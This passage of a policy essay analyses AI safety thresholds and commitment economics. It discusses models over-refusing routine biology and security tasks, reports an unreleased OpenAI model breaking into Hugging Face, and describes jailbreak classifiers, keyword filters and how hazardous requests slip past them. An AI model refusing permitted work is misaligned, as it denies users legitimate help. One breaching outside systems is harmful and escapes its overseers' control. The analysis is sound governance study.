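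These figures leave out the price itself, which is harmless only if somebody receives it. Economists call a cost that benefits nobody "money burning". Amador and colleagues thought the best arrangement never included it when there are only two levels of need, or at the point where the minimum-savings rule starts to bind. Ambrus and Egorov corrected both results in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, so deliberate waste is sometimes part of the best contract. In the example, though, the executives pay the price a quarter of the time. If it is pure waste, it adds 4 to the average cost, bringing it to 6.7, which is worse than plain discretion.

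So it matters what a developer has to give up to raise a threshold. If it had to fund independent tests of its model, it would be paying for something other people could use. Losing trust is closer to money burning, since the public is also worse off when it can't believe the company's next promise.

In 1992, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied the idea of an exit with a penalty to central banks. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds badly to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the option of dismissing him, at some penalty to itself. The penalty protects him in ordinary times, but he has to give way when a shock is extreme enough to make dismissal worthwhile.

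In a later article, Lohmann argues that the penalty politicians face for overriding a central bank depends on an audience, the people who would punish the government for going back on its word. The penalty therefore lies somewhere between infinite and zero, the two values other scholars had in effect assumed. Some breaches ruin an institution's credibility, while others go unpunished because nobody notices or cares enough to complain. If the same is true of AI developers, a company can write an escape clause but can't choose the penalty for using it, which depends on who is paying attention at the time.

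Heavy penalties for breaking a commitment also affect what people promise in the first place. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that stronger commitments carry larger penalties when broken, and that this is a key reason why policymakers hold back from making them. If critics punish a company heavily for every revision to a safety threshold, its next threshold may be vaguer.

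### Rules that the decider can simply break

The arrangements described so far assume that somebody can hold the executives to the rule. Most AI safety frameworks give nobody that power, so the closest parallel in economics is a government that has a budget rule and full control of the budget.

Ninety-two countries had budget rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, but governments comply only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022). The paper analyzes what rule a society should write for a government that wants to spend too much, knows more than the public about what is needed, and can ignore the rule. The public can only threaten penalties, which have an upper limit and hurt the public as well as the government. For instance, when a government breaks its budget rule, investors often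 demand higher interest, which taxpayers end up paying.

Halac and Yared find that a penalty should be either the largest available or zero. Every penalty also hurts the public, and mild penalties for mild offenses do too much harm for the discipline they add. Under a further condition on how shocks are distributed, the best rule is a limit on the deficit, with the largest available penalty for exceeding it.

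How strict the limit should be depends on the penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is harsh enough, the public can set the limit it would choose for a government that could not disobey. As the penalty gets weaker, the best limit gets looser, and more governments break it anyway. When very bad shocks are also rare, it can be best to keep a fairly strict limit and accept that a government will break it in a crisis and take the penalty. Such a breach is part of the design, and the paper compares it to an escape clause.

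The toy model behaves similarly. Suppose the largest penalty the public can impose is 4, and that imposing a penalty hurts the public as much as the company. If the threshold is set at the best guess, the executives break it half the time, and the total loss including penalties is 5.3. If the public accepts a threshold 3 points higher, the executives break it about one time in six and the loss falls to 4.1, which is still no better than the loss of 4 under discretion. In this model, a published threshold achieves very little when ignorance is large and penalties are weak.

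Penalties that hurt only the offender would do much better. Halac and Yared note that graduated penalties could then produce the best outcome for society, if the range of available penalties were wide enough. In the toy model, executives whose bias is 2 gain at a rate of 4 per point when they start raising the threshold above its right level, so a fine of 4 per point would remove the temptation and leave them free to use everything they know. Somebody would have to collect the fine, and whoever set it would have to know *b*.

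A rule that people keep only some of the time can still be useful. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) study quasi commitment, in which a central bank makes the best plan it can but, with a constant probability, gives in to the temptation to break it. Full commitment and full discretion are the two extremes. In the toy model with *s* = 1 and *b* = 2, a rule that the company keeps half the time gives an average loss of 2.5, halfway between 1 for a rule it always keeps and 4 for discretion.

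The model assumes a constant probability for convenience, but governments break their limits mostly under pressure, and a company is likely to do the same. If it keeps its threshold whenever that is easy and drops it whenever a big release is at stake, a 50 percent compliance record could be worth much less than the halfway figure.

### Rules and standards in law

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a law against driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a judge decides what a standard requires afterward.

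Rules usually cost more to write than standards, because somebody has to do the research in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the law requires and a court has to work it out again. So a rule pays off when many people will need the answer. Very few companies will ever reach a given AI threshold, which is a reason not to spend heavily on research to place it precisely in advance, unless several developers share the result.

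Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as a law intends if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. Thresholds have the same advantage. Protecting a model's weights from thieves takes a long time, and a security team that knows which capability will trigger the requirement can start work before the model exists, while a team that has to wait for an executive's judgment can't. The toy model leaves out this benefit, which would remain even if the bias *b* were zero.

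He also separates timing from detail, which people often confuse. Both rules and standards can be crude or very complicated. Critics who complain that an early threshold catches harmless AI models and misses dangerous ones are often objecting to its crudeness, and a more detailed threshold might satisfy them without any delay.

By this test, some AI thresholds are not rules. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold is closer to a standard, because the company decides what it covers after seeing the test results. The bias in the toy model could still affect how the company interprets that phrase, even if the text stays the same.

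### What the toy model leaves out

The model's first omission is competition between developers, which affects most of its quantities. A false alarm does more damage to a company if a competitor takes its customers in the meantime, so *f* rises. The loss from a missed danger may fall for the individual company, because a rival's model would have caused the same harm anyway. Both changes raise the best threshold for each company, so every company can calculate correctly and they can still collectively end up with thresholds that are too high. If every developer kept the same threshold, none would fall behind by stopping, so *f* would fall and a much lower threshold would make sense for all of them. Because the toy model has only one developer, it can't be used to distinguish a selfish escape clause from a reasonable one.

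The figures above are averages, which are a sensible guide when losses are moderate and people get many attempts, but are less reliable when a single mistake could be catastrophic. If missing a danger would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula puts the threshold where there is one chance in a thousand that the danger has already begun. With *s* = 3 and a bell curve, that is about 9 points below the best guess. But the bell curve is an assumption, and nobody has evidence about the one-in-a-thousand case. Two curves that look identical near the middle can give very different thresholds, so the result depends most on the part of the curve that people know least about. An even larger *m* pushes the threshold so low that it amounts to a ban on building the systems, and people who think the stakes are that high tend to argue for a ban directly.

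Finally, the model leaves out disagreement about *b*, which keeps the dispute going. Suppose *s* is 2, so a fixed rule has a loss of 4. A company that thinks its bias is half a point will expect discretion to have a loss of 0.25, while a critic who thinks the bias is 4 points will expect a loss of 16. They can agree on everything else in the model and still reach opposite conclusions. Laboratory studies can reduce *s*, but there is no similar way to measure *b* in advance. The company is also likely to underestimate its own bias, because motivated reasoning is hard to notice in oneself.

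A ceiling helps here more than a fixed rule does. Amador and colleagues show that their result still holds when the strength of the temptation is uncertain, so the two sides can agree to have a ceiling without agreeing on how biased the executives will be. They would still argue about how high to set it, since a stronger temptation calls for a stricter limit. But they do need to agree on the direction of the bias. A few people think the staff who run safety tests are the biased ones and set thresholds too low. Someone who believes this would want a minimum threshold, which a ceiling doesn't provide.

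## How thresholds written early turn out wrong

The toy model assumes a misplaced threshold is on the right scale but too high or too low. Some real thresholds have instead measured a quantity that became a worse indicator of the danger, and others named a level that nobody could test for. In one case a company dropped a category of danger that it perhaps should have kept. Waiting for more knowledge would have prevented only some of these failures. The recorded cases also can't show how often early thresholds fail, because thresholds get attention mainly when somebody revises or attacks them.

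### Limits on training compute

The best-known legal thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the US government. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so 10,000 of them would need a little over five weeks to reach the EU threshold.

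Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain the use of training compute as a threshold through a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's error on its training task, in a regular pattern known as scaling laws. Models with lower error are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these correlations is loose, so compute is only a crude proxy for risk, but it has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $70 million in rented chips. And with the methods of the time, a developer that cut its compute to stay under the threshold would have ended up with a weaker model.

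That last advantage has weakened the most. A model can now use far more computation when it answers, by reasoning at length or by attempting a problem many times. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it this way, although many of the techniques reached a plateau that extra computation could not overcome. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations but might take only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation at run time. The European and American thresholds don't count run-time computation.

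Training methods have also changed. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then post-train it to behave usefully. Until late 2024 they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, new methods for training models to reason then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 came later and did better on many tasks, including coding. These are estimates, and the group expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total.

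The damage depends on where the threshold is set. Epoch AI notes that for two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, which Epoch estimates at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That puts most of those models above the European threshold and below the American one. The European threshold would have kept covering them even though compute no longer ranked models correctly, while the American threshold would have missed them.

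Small specialist models can fall below both thresholds. ESM3, a biology model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it should count anyway, because the Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent.

Another complaint is that the thresholds cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For 10²⁶ operations, they forecast 45 to 148, up from two. They also estimated that a threshold covering every model within a factor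 of ten of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

Enforcement will cost more as more models cross a compute threshold, but that doesn't show the threshold is in the wrong place. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations is dangerous, it stays dangerous when a rival trains a bigger one, and a threshold that rose with the largest models would eventually exempt it. Heim and Koessler point out that even the direction of a correction is unclear. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Evidence that models near the threshold are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is cheaper computing that brings small firms under the rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden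 on their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want them to do less than critics assume. Heim and Koessler want them only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer study. Tests of a model's actual abilities would then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before fully assessing the risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar view, and Ansari, who wants new rules for run-time use, still considers compute a useful pre-screen.

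A filter can catch many harmless models if studying them more closely takes little effort, but it must not miss many dangerous ones. By that standard, run-time reasoning and specialist biology models, which a threshold can miss, are more serious problems than a forecast that several hundred models will cross it. The European rule does a little more than filter, since developers above the threshold must also reduce the risks they find and secure the model. On Epoch AI's estimates, the European threshold has worked as a filter for the leading general-purpose models, and the American one would not have.

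### Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy

Companies mostly base their thresholds on models' abilities, which are more closely tied to the danger than compute is but much harder to measure. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, that is, to keep copies of itself running without human help. The policy defined early signs as a 50 percent success rate on a list of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours.

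The tasks on the list were placeholders. When Anthropic next tested its models, it used different tasks, which it considered a stronger test. It later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment before such a change.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint" that kept the two-to-eight-hour software tasks. A model that reaches the checkpoint no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically, but Anthropic has to test it further and aims to have the ASL-3 security measures in place, or nearly so, by that point.

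This was a weaker commitment, but both the original threshold and the safeguards it triggered had faults. Being able to do half a day's programming is far short of being able to self-replicate, which would also require a model to earn money, rent computers and resist attempts to shut it down. The ASL-3 safeguards also fitted the risk badly, because they mostly guard against thieves and malicious users, while the danger from a self-replicating model is what the model itself might do.

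The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which a model could reach in either of two ways. It could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely, or it could dramatically speed up progress in AI. Anthropic gave the speed-up a number. It estimated that the "effective" training compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024, by multiplying three factors:

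- 4.2 for the growth in physical compute;
- 2.8 for better algorithms;
- 3 for improvements after training, which was an informal guess.

Two years of such progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or roughly a 1,000-fold increase.

Nobody can observe effective compute directly. Testers have to infer it from noisy benchmark scores, so the number is less exact than it looks. The definition also requires more than a doubling of research progress. If physical compute keeps growing 4.2-fold, the other two factors together have to rise from 8.4 to about 290, or from about three doublings a year to about eight. A company that waits to observe a 1,000-fold increase over a full year will detect the acceleration only after it has happened.

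An entry-level researcher was easier to picture, but the ability to replace one was no easier to test for. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had "saturated" most of its automated tests of this ability, so the scores could no longer help to rule it out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Later that month it issued the version of its policy that referred to compressing two years of progress into one, wording it had to clarify in April.

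Anthropic may well have been right to require stronger safeguards once a model can do a junior researcher's whole job, but its method for telling whether a model had reached that level failed. An untestable threshold can be worse than one set at the wrong level, which at least triggers at a known point.

### ASL-3 and the grey zone

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it did not claim that the model had crossed it. In one test, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Writing a good plan is far from having a weapon, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to its limits to dismiss, so it adopted the safeguards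 as a precaution despite their considerable expense.

The best evidence on the laboratory side comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those who had AI models to help them, 5.2 percent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet.

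Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers that small, the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error included the possibility of no benefit.

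The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, since it would have detected one if AI had let a third of the novices succeed. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. The trial also tested only novices, so it has little bearing on how much AI helps a trained biologist. If the mid-2025 models were harmless in novices' hands, ASL-3 was a false alarm, but the toy model shows that a false alarm does not prove the threshold was in the wrong place.

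Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of these policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own, concluded from the company's experience with ASL-3 that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line". Nine months after activating it, and despite a well-resourced trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A single line would have to come early enough to stop companies from imposing serious risk, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

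His evidence comes from biology, where nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would settle the question. In computer security, testers can let a model attack a copy of a real system and see whether it gets in. OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out "critical" cyberattack ability in Astra to concluding that the model had it. But the company was judging its own model by its own definition, and persuading a government would be a further step. The width of the grey zone probably depends on how closely a test can imitate the harm.

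Evidence of high risk would also be lacking if the risk were low. In that case, there may be a threshold after all, and Anthropic's models had not reached it by early 2026. The trial was too small, and its models too old, to distinguish this from Karnofsky's explanation. Larger trials, repeated as models improve, could help. But trials take months, so their results always describe the previous generation of models, and this delay accounts for part of the grey zone.

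Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on using a threshold both to tell a company when to act and to convince others that the danger is real. A company that only wants to know when to strengthen its safeguards doesn't need outside agreement. It can set its threshold at the point where it can no longer show that the risk is low, which is in effect what Anthropic did. A company that stops development and hopes that rivals or governments will follow does need to convince others, and in the grey zone it probably can't. So his argument is strong against promises to halt unilaterally but much weaker against thresholds that trigger safeguards. Even with those thresholds, the company still decides when its evidence of safety is too weak.

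### Dropping persuasion

OpenAI's framework contains an error that may run in the opposite direction. The company set a threshold for persuasion early and removed it when it knew more. The 2023 version tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. A model reached "medium" if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, and "critical" if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

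OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped persuasion as a category. The company said it would deal with it through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its misuse investigations. The new framework tracks an ability only if the harm would be severe and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these conditions badly because its effects build up over many conversations, and it is difficult to connect any one conversation to a disaster.

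In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Under the 2023 definitions, a model that beats champion debaters is well past "medium", but it is not clearly near "critical", because giving to charity rarely goes against anyone's natural interest. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not show that persuasive AI causes harm on the scale that OpenAI's 2025 framework requires. OpenAI can reasonably say its decision was right by its own criteria.

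A critic could respond that the criteria were wrong. Once OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, its framework no longer required it to rate how persuasive new models were, or to prepare safeguards before a model reached a higher level. If persuasion does turn out to be dangerous, the company will have had neither the ratings nor the safeguards while models were quickly becoming more persuasive.

The misplacement argument implies that people who wait will know more and choose better. OpenAI's staff had 16 more months of experience when they revised their list in April 2025 than when they published the first version, but the evidence since then has made the original list look better. This is only one case, and it is still open, so it can't establish a pattern. But it does show that a later decision can be wrong about a danger that an earlier one got right.

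### Which errors were foreseeable

It was foreseeable that a fixed compute threshold would catch more models every year, because the compute used to train AI models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. European legislators planned for this. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so the Commission has had the power to update the threshold if it is now out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says the Act's updating mechanisms go some way toward making it future-proof. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed adding regular review periods.

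Anthropic knew in 2023 that its replication tasks were provisional. More experience with models might have helped it choose better tasks, but it could have noticed without that experience that ASL-3 safeguards were poorly suited to a model that copies itself.

The saturation of the AI-research tests was predictable for a different reason. Such tests are deliberately easier than the real work, so any improving model will eventually pass them. Anthropic could have planned harder replacements, though the only good way to test whether a model can do a whole job may have been to give it the job.

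The grey zone was partly foreseeable. Everyone involved in 2023 knew that no one could ethically test whether novices can make a real weapon, but nobody had a good basis for guessing whether the resulting uncertainty would last weeks or years. METR nevertheless advised a company using its escape clause to be clear that AI systems posed immediate catastrophic risks, which assumes that the company would be able to tell. Karnofsky later said that this language was based on an overestimate of how much the tests would reveal.

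In 2025, OpenAI had reason to expect its models to become more persuasive, since it had rated GPT-4o higher on persuasion than in any other category. Whether greater persuasiveness would cause severe harm was uncertain then and still is.

Of the errors in early thresholds, the failure to foresee how the link between training compute and ability would weaken is the hardest to blame on anyone. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that pre-training might come to matter less, but they expected any such shift to be gradual. They recommended leaving post-training out of the count because it usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. New post-training methods for reasoning appeared around September 2024, and a year later Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could scale up the compute for them tenfold every four months. A recital to the EU's AI Act includes post-training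 in the total, so European lawmakers were better prepared, perhaps by luck. A legislature that had waited until late 2025 could have written a better rule for those methods, but it would have had no more warning of the next change than Heim and Koessler had of this one.

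## What it costs to keep a badly placed threshold

A company that comes to doubt one of its thresholds can keep obeying it, but according to the misplacement argument, this brings needless costs. A cost is needless if the same effort would reduce risk much more when used another way. A high cost or a false alarm isn't enough to show this, since every safeguard costs something and even a well-placed threshold usually triggered early in the toy model. Karnofsky similarly wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can "per unit of business pain".

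The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the company would have done without the threshold. The threshold did harm if it kept engineers from fixing more serious weaknesses, but even a badly placed threshold may have done some good if they would otherwise have built product features.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that had to obey the rule, and much of it from Karnofsky. He had been pushing to change the policy for about a year when he published his account in February 2026, so he had a reason to stress its faults. Outsiders have measured one cost, the refusal of legitimate requests, but some of them work for firms that would gain from fewer refusals. Evidence of costs inside the company comes almost entirely from Anthropic itself.

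### Computing power and refused requests

Anthropic's main ASL-3 defense against jailbreaks is a set of classifiers trained on artificial conversations that illustrate a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The classifiers use computing power on every conversation, even harmless ones, and sometimes block harmless requests.

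Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 outsiders spent two months trying to break. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power. An improved version, announced in February 2025, increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

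About a year later, extra computing and refusals of harmless queries were both much lower. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1 percent and the refusals at 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. Most of the saving came from checking conversations in two stages. A tiny detector checks every conversation by reading the internal values the model produces as it writes, which takes almost no extra computing. It passes the suspicious conversations, about 5.5 percent of the traffic, to a larger classifier that reads the question and the answer together.

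The company describes the new refusal rate as an 87 percent drop, which is correct if the old rate was 0.38 percent. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the technical paper on the new system, give 0.073 percent for their own version of the older system, which makes the drop only about a third. The saving in computing is better supported. They put the new system at 3.5 percent of the old one's overhead, and 3.5 percent of 23.7 is a little under 1. Their paper passed peer review for a major machine-learning conference, although reviewers can't rerun a company's private traffic.

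Anyone who called ASL-3 needlessly expensive in early 2025 was judging it by the first version of its main safeguard. The cost of running that safeguard later fell more than twentyfold, while the threshold stayed the same. This figure excludes the staff time spent building the classifiers, which may well have been the larger expense.

OpenAI's newest safeguard still uses a lot of computing. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company extended its monitoring of models that use tools during training and testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20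 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine", which overstates it, because the company doesn't monitor all its computing.

This cost is hard to call needless. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that broke out and so was not monitoring it. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and, in its own words, incurred "great cost and delays" while it rebuilt its research environments. The episode is better evidence of the cost of adding a safeguard late than of the cost of keeping a badly placed threshold.

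### Biologists and security teams

A refusal rate of one in 2,000 is an average over all users, but most people never ask a chatbot about toxins, so the refusals fall mainly on a small group. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these diversions by about 85 percent in testing, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The company said the alternative had been to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months, so the restrictions on biologists let other customers have it sooner.

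Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), a team of 16 outside researchers, half of them from two biotechnology firms, tested for this kind of cost in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One hazardous task was to help produce an unnamed protein that could be recognized as toxic only by analyzing the attached file. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Claude Opus models refused the largest share of both.

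Nearly every combination refused more routine tasks than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model started reasoning, and the filters seemed to react to words such as "pathogen". Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid such words, which biased the comparison against the filters. They also note that a careful developer might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, a working biologist would run into these refusals often, and refusing the antivenom task does little to stop someone who hides a toxin in a file.

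In *RefusalBench*, a larger test on protein design, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts that kept the task the same and changed only the danger of the protein, from harmless to potentially usable in a weapon. They work at a company that had run into such refusals. On identical prompts, refusal rates for 19 models ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as through the others, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 78.

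A high refusal rate would be easier to defend if it came with better judgment. Weidener and colleagues measured judgment as the share of dangerous prompts a model refused minus the share of harmless prompts it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at refusing the dangerous prompts. This is about the closest the outside evidence comes to showing that the extra refusals were unnecessary.

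These results don't show that the ASL-3 threshold caused the refusals, since the model with the highest refusal rate was Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that was not among METR's twelve developers with published frameworks. Security work has a similar problem, although Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at the time. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 real examples from a student competition in defending computer networks. The models refused requests that contained security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 percent of requests to make systems harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyze malicious software.

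A company can improve its filters without changing a threshold, or it can narrow what they block. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its latest security filters blocked 60 percent fewer harmless requests, in part because the company now let the model search for software vulnerabilities, but not write code to exploit them.

Whether refusals are needless also depends on how much the model could help a malicious user without the filter. If the mid-2025 models gave novices no real help, blocking a biologist's question at the time prevented no harm. Anthropic's tests indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. If those results are right, blocking the same question in 2026 might prevent harm.

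### Security work that came second

ASL-3 also requires Anthropic to protect its models' weights. According to Karnofsky, the company concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Weights are very large files, so a low limit makes theft slow and easier to notice. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at a hundredth of that speed.

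Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries about the work they displaced, the unglamorous fixing of many small weaknesses across the company. Most of those fixes protect against several kinds of attack. An intruder who can't copy the weights might still steal research or tamper with a system, and a limit on outgoing data does little to prevent either.

Staff also disagreed about what the rule required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the rule did not cover such insiders, and he believes the company probably met that standard without its limits on outgoing data. If he is right, those limits, the company's most prominent security project, did not affect whether it complied under either reading.

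He worries about the displacement but has not measured it. He also says the rule made Anthropic build up its security capacity faster, which he considers good. With a smaller security effort, the small weaknesses might have received no more attention. To know whether the rule displaced work on them, an outsider would need to see the budget before and after the rule and a list of the projects that staff postponed.

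Karnofsky warns that staff who consider a safeguard unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. People in the field call this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. Karnofsky describes it as a general risk of burdensome rules. The biology tests show what it could look like, since a filter that reacts to the word "toxin" seems strict but still lets through a request to produce one that the user never names. Nobody has shown that Anthropic or any other developer built its filters to satisfy a rule's wording at the expense of its purpose. Jailbreak testing also makes it harder to pass off a weak filter as effective, because testers look for ways to ask without using the obvious words.

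### Pressure not to find that a model has crossed

The costs described so far arise after a company accepts that a model has reached a threshold. If those costs are very high, they can also affect whether the company accepts that the model has reached it.

Anthropic's old policy had further thresholds above the ones that triggered ASL-3, for more serious help with weapons and for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. People generally understood the policy to require that the model weights be safe from state-backed thieves by then. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

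He wrote that declaring a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He expected the public to gain little while rivals carried on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions.

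In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, describe the same incentive and say that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. They are reporting Anthropic's reasoning here, so their account isn't independent evidence. Their own analysis concerns the policy's escape clause, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot. So an escape clause may only move the pressure to a different finding, in this case how much risk the model adds.

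The same incentive weakens Halac and Yared's case for very heavy penalties, because it assumes that the public can see when a government exceeds its deficit limit. An AI company usually runs the tests, interprets them and bears the penalty. A heavier penalty makes it more reluctant to cross the threshold, but also more inclined to read an unclear result as a pass, and most results in the grey zone are unclear.

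The evidence for this idea is weak. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it merely could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and by then it had the safeguards ready. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra might have reached "Critical", even though this meant stopping much of its work on the model until that work met stricter security standards. But OpenAI's rule called for safeguards during development, which the company could build in weeks, and the announcement came soon after an embarrassing break-in. Neither company faced the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared. The two cases fit his view that companies will report bad news when they can bear the consequences, but they don't show what happens when companies can't.

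Relaxing what a company must do when a model crosses a threshold does not remove the commercial pressure to release it. The company may report the danger honestly and release the model anyway. Karnofsky prefers this to the old arrangement because he thinks staff can write more candid risk assessments if no drastic step follows from them. Someone worried about self-interest would answer that candor does little good if the release goes ahead regardless. Both could accept an outside tester who loses nothing by reporting that a model has crossed the threshold.

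### What the rule got the company to build

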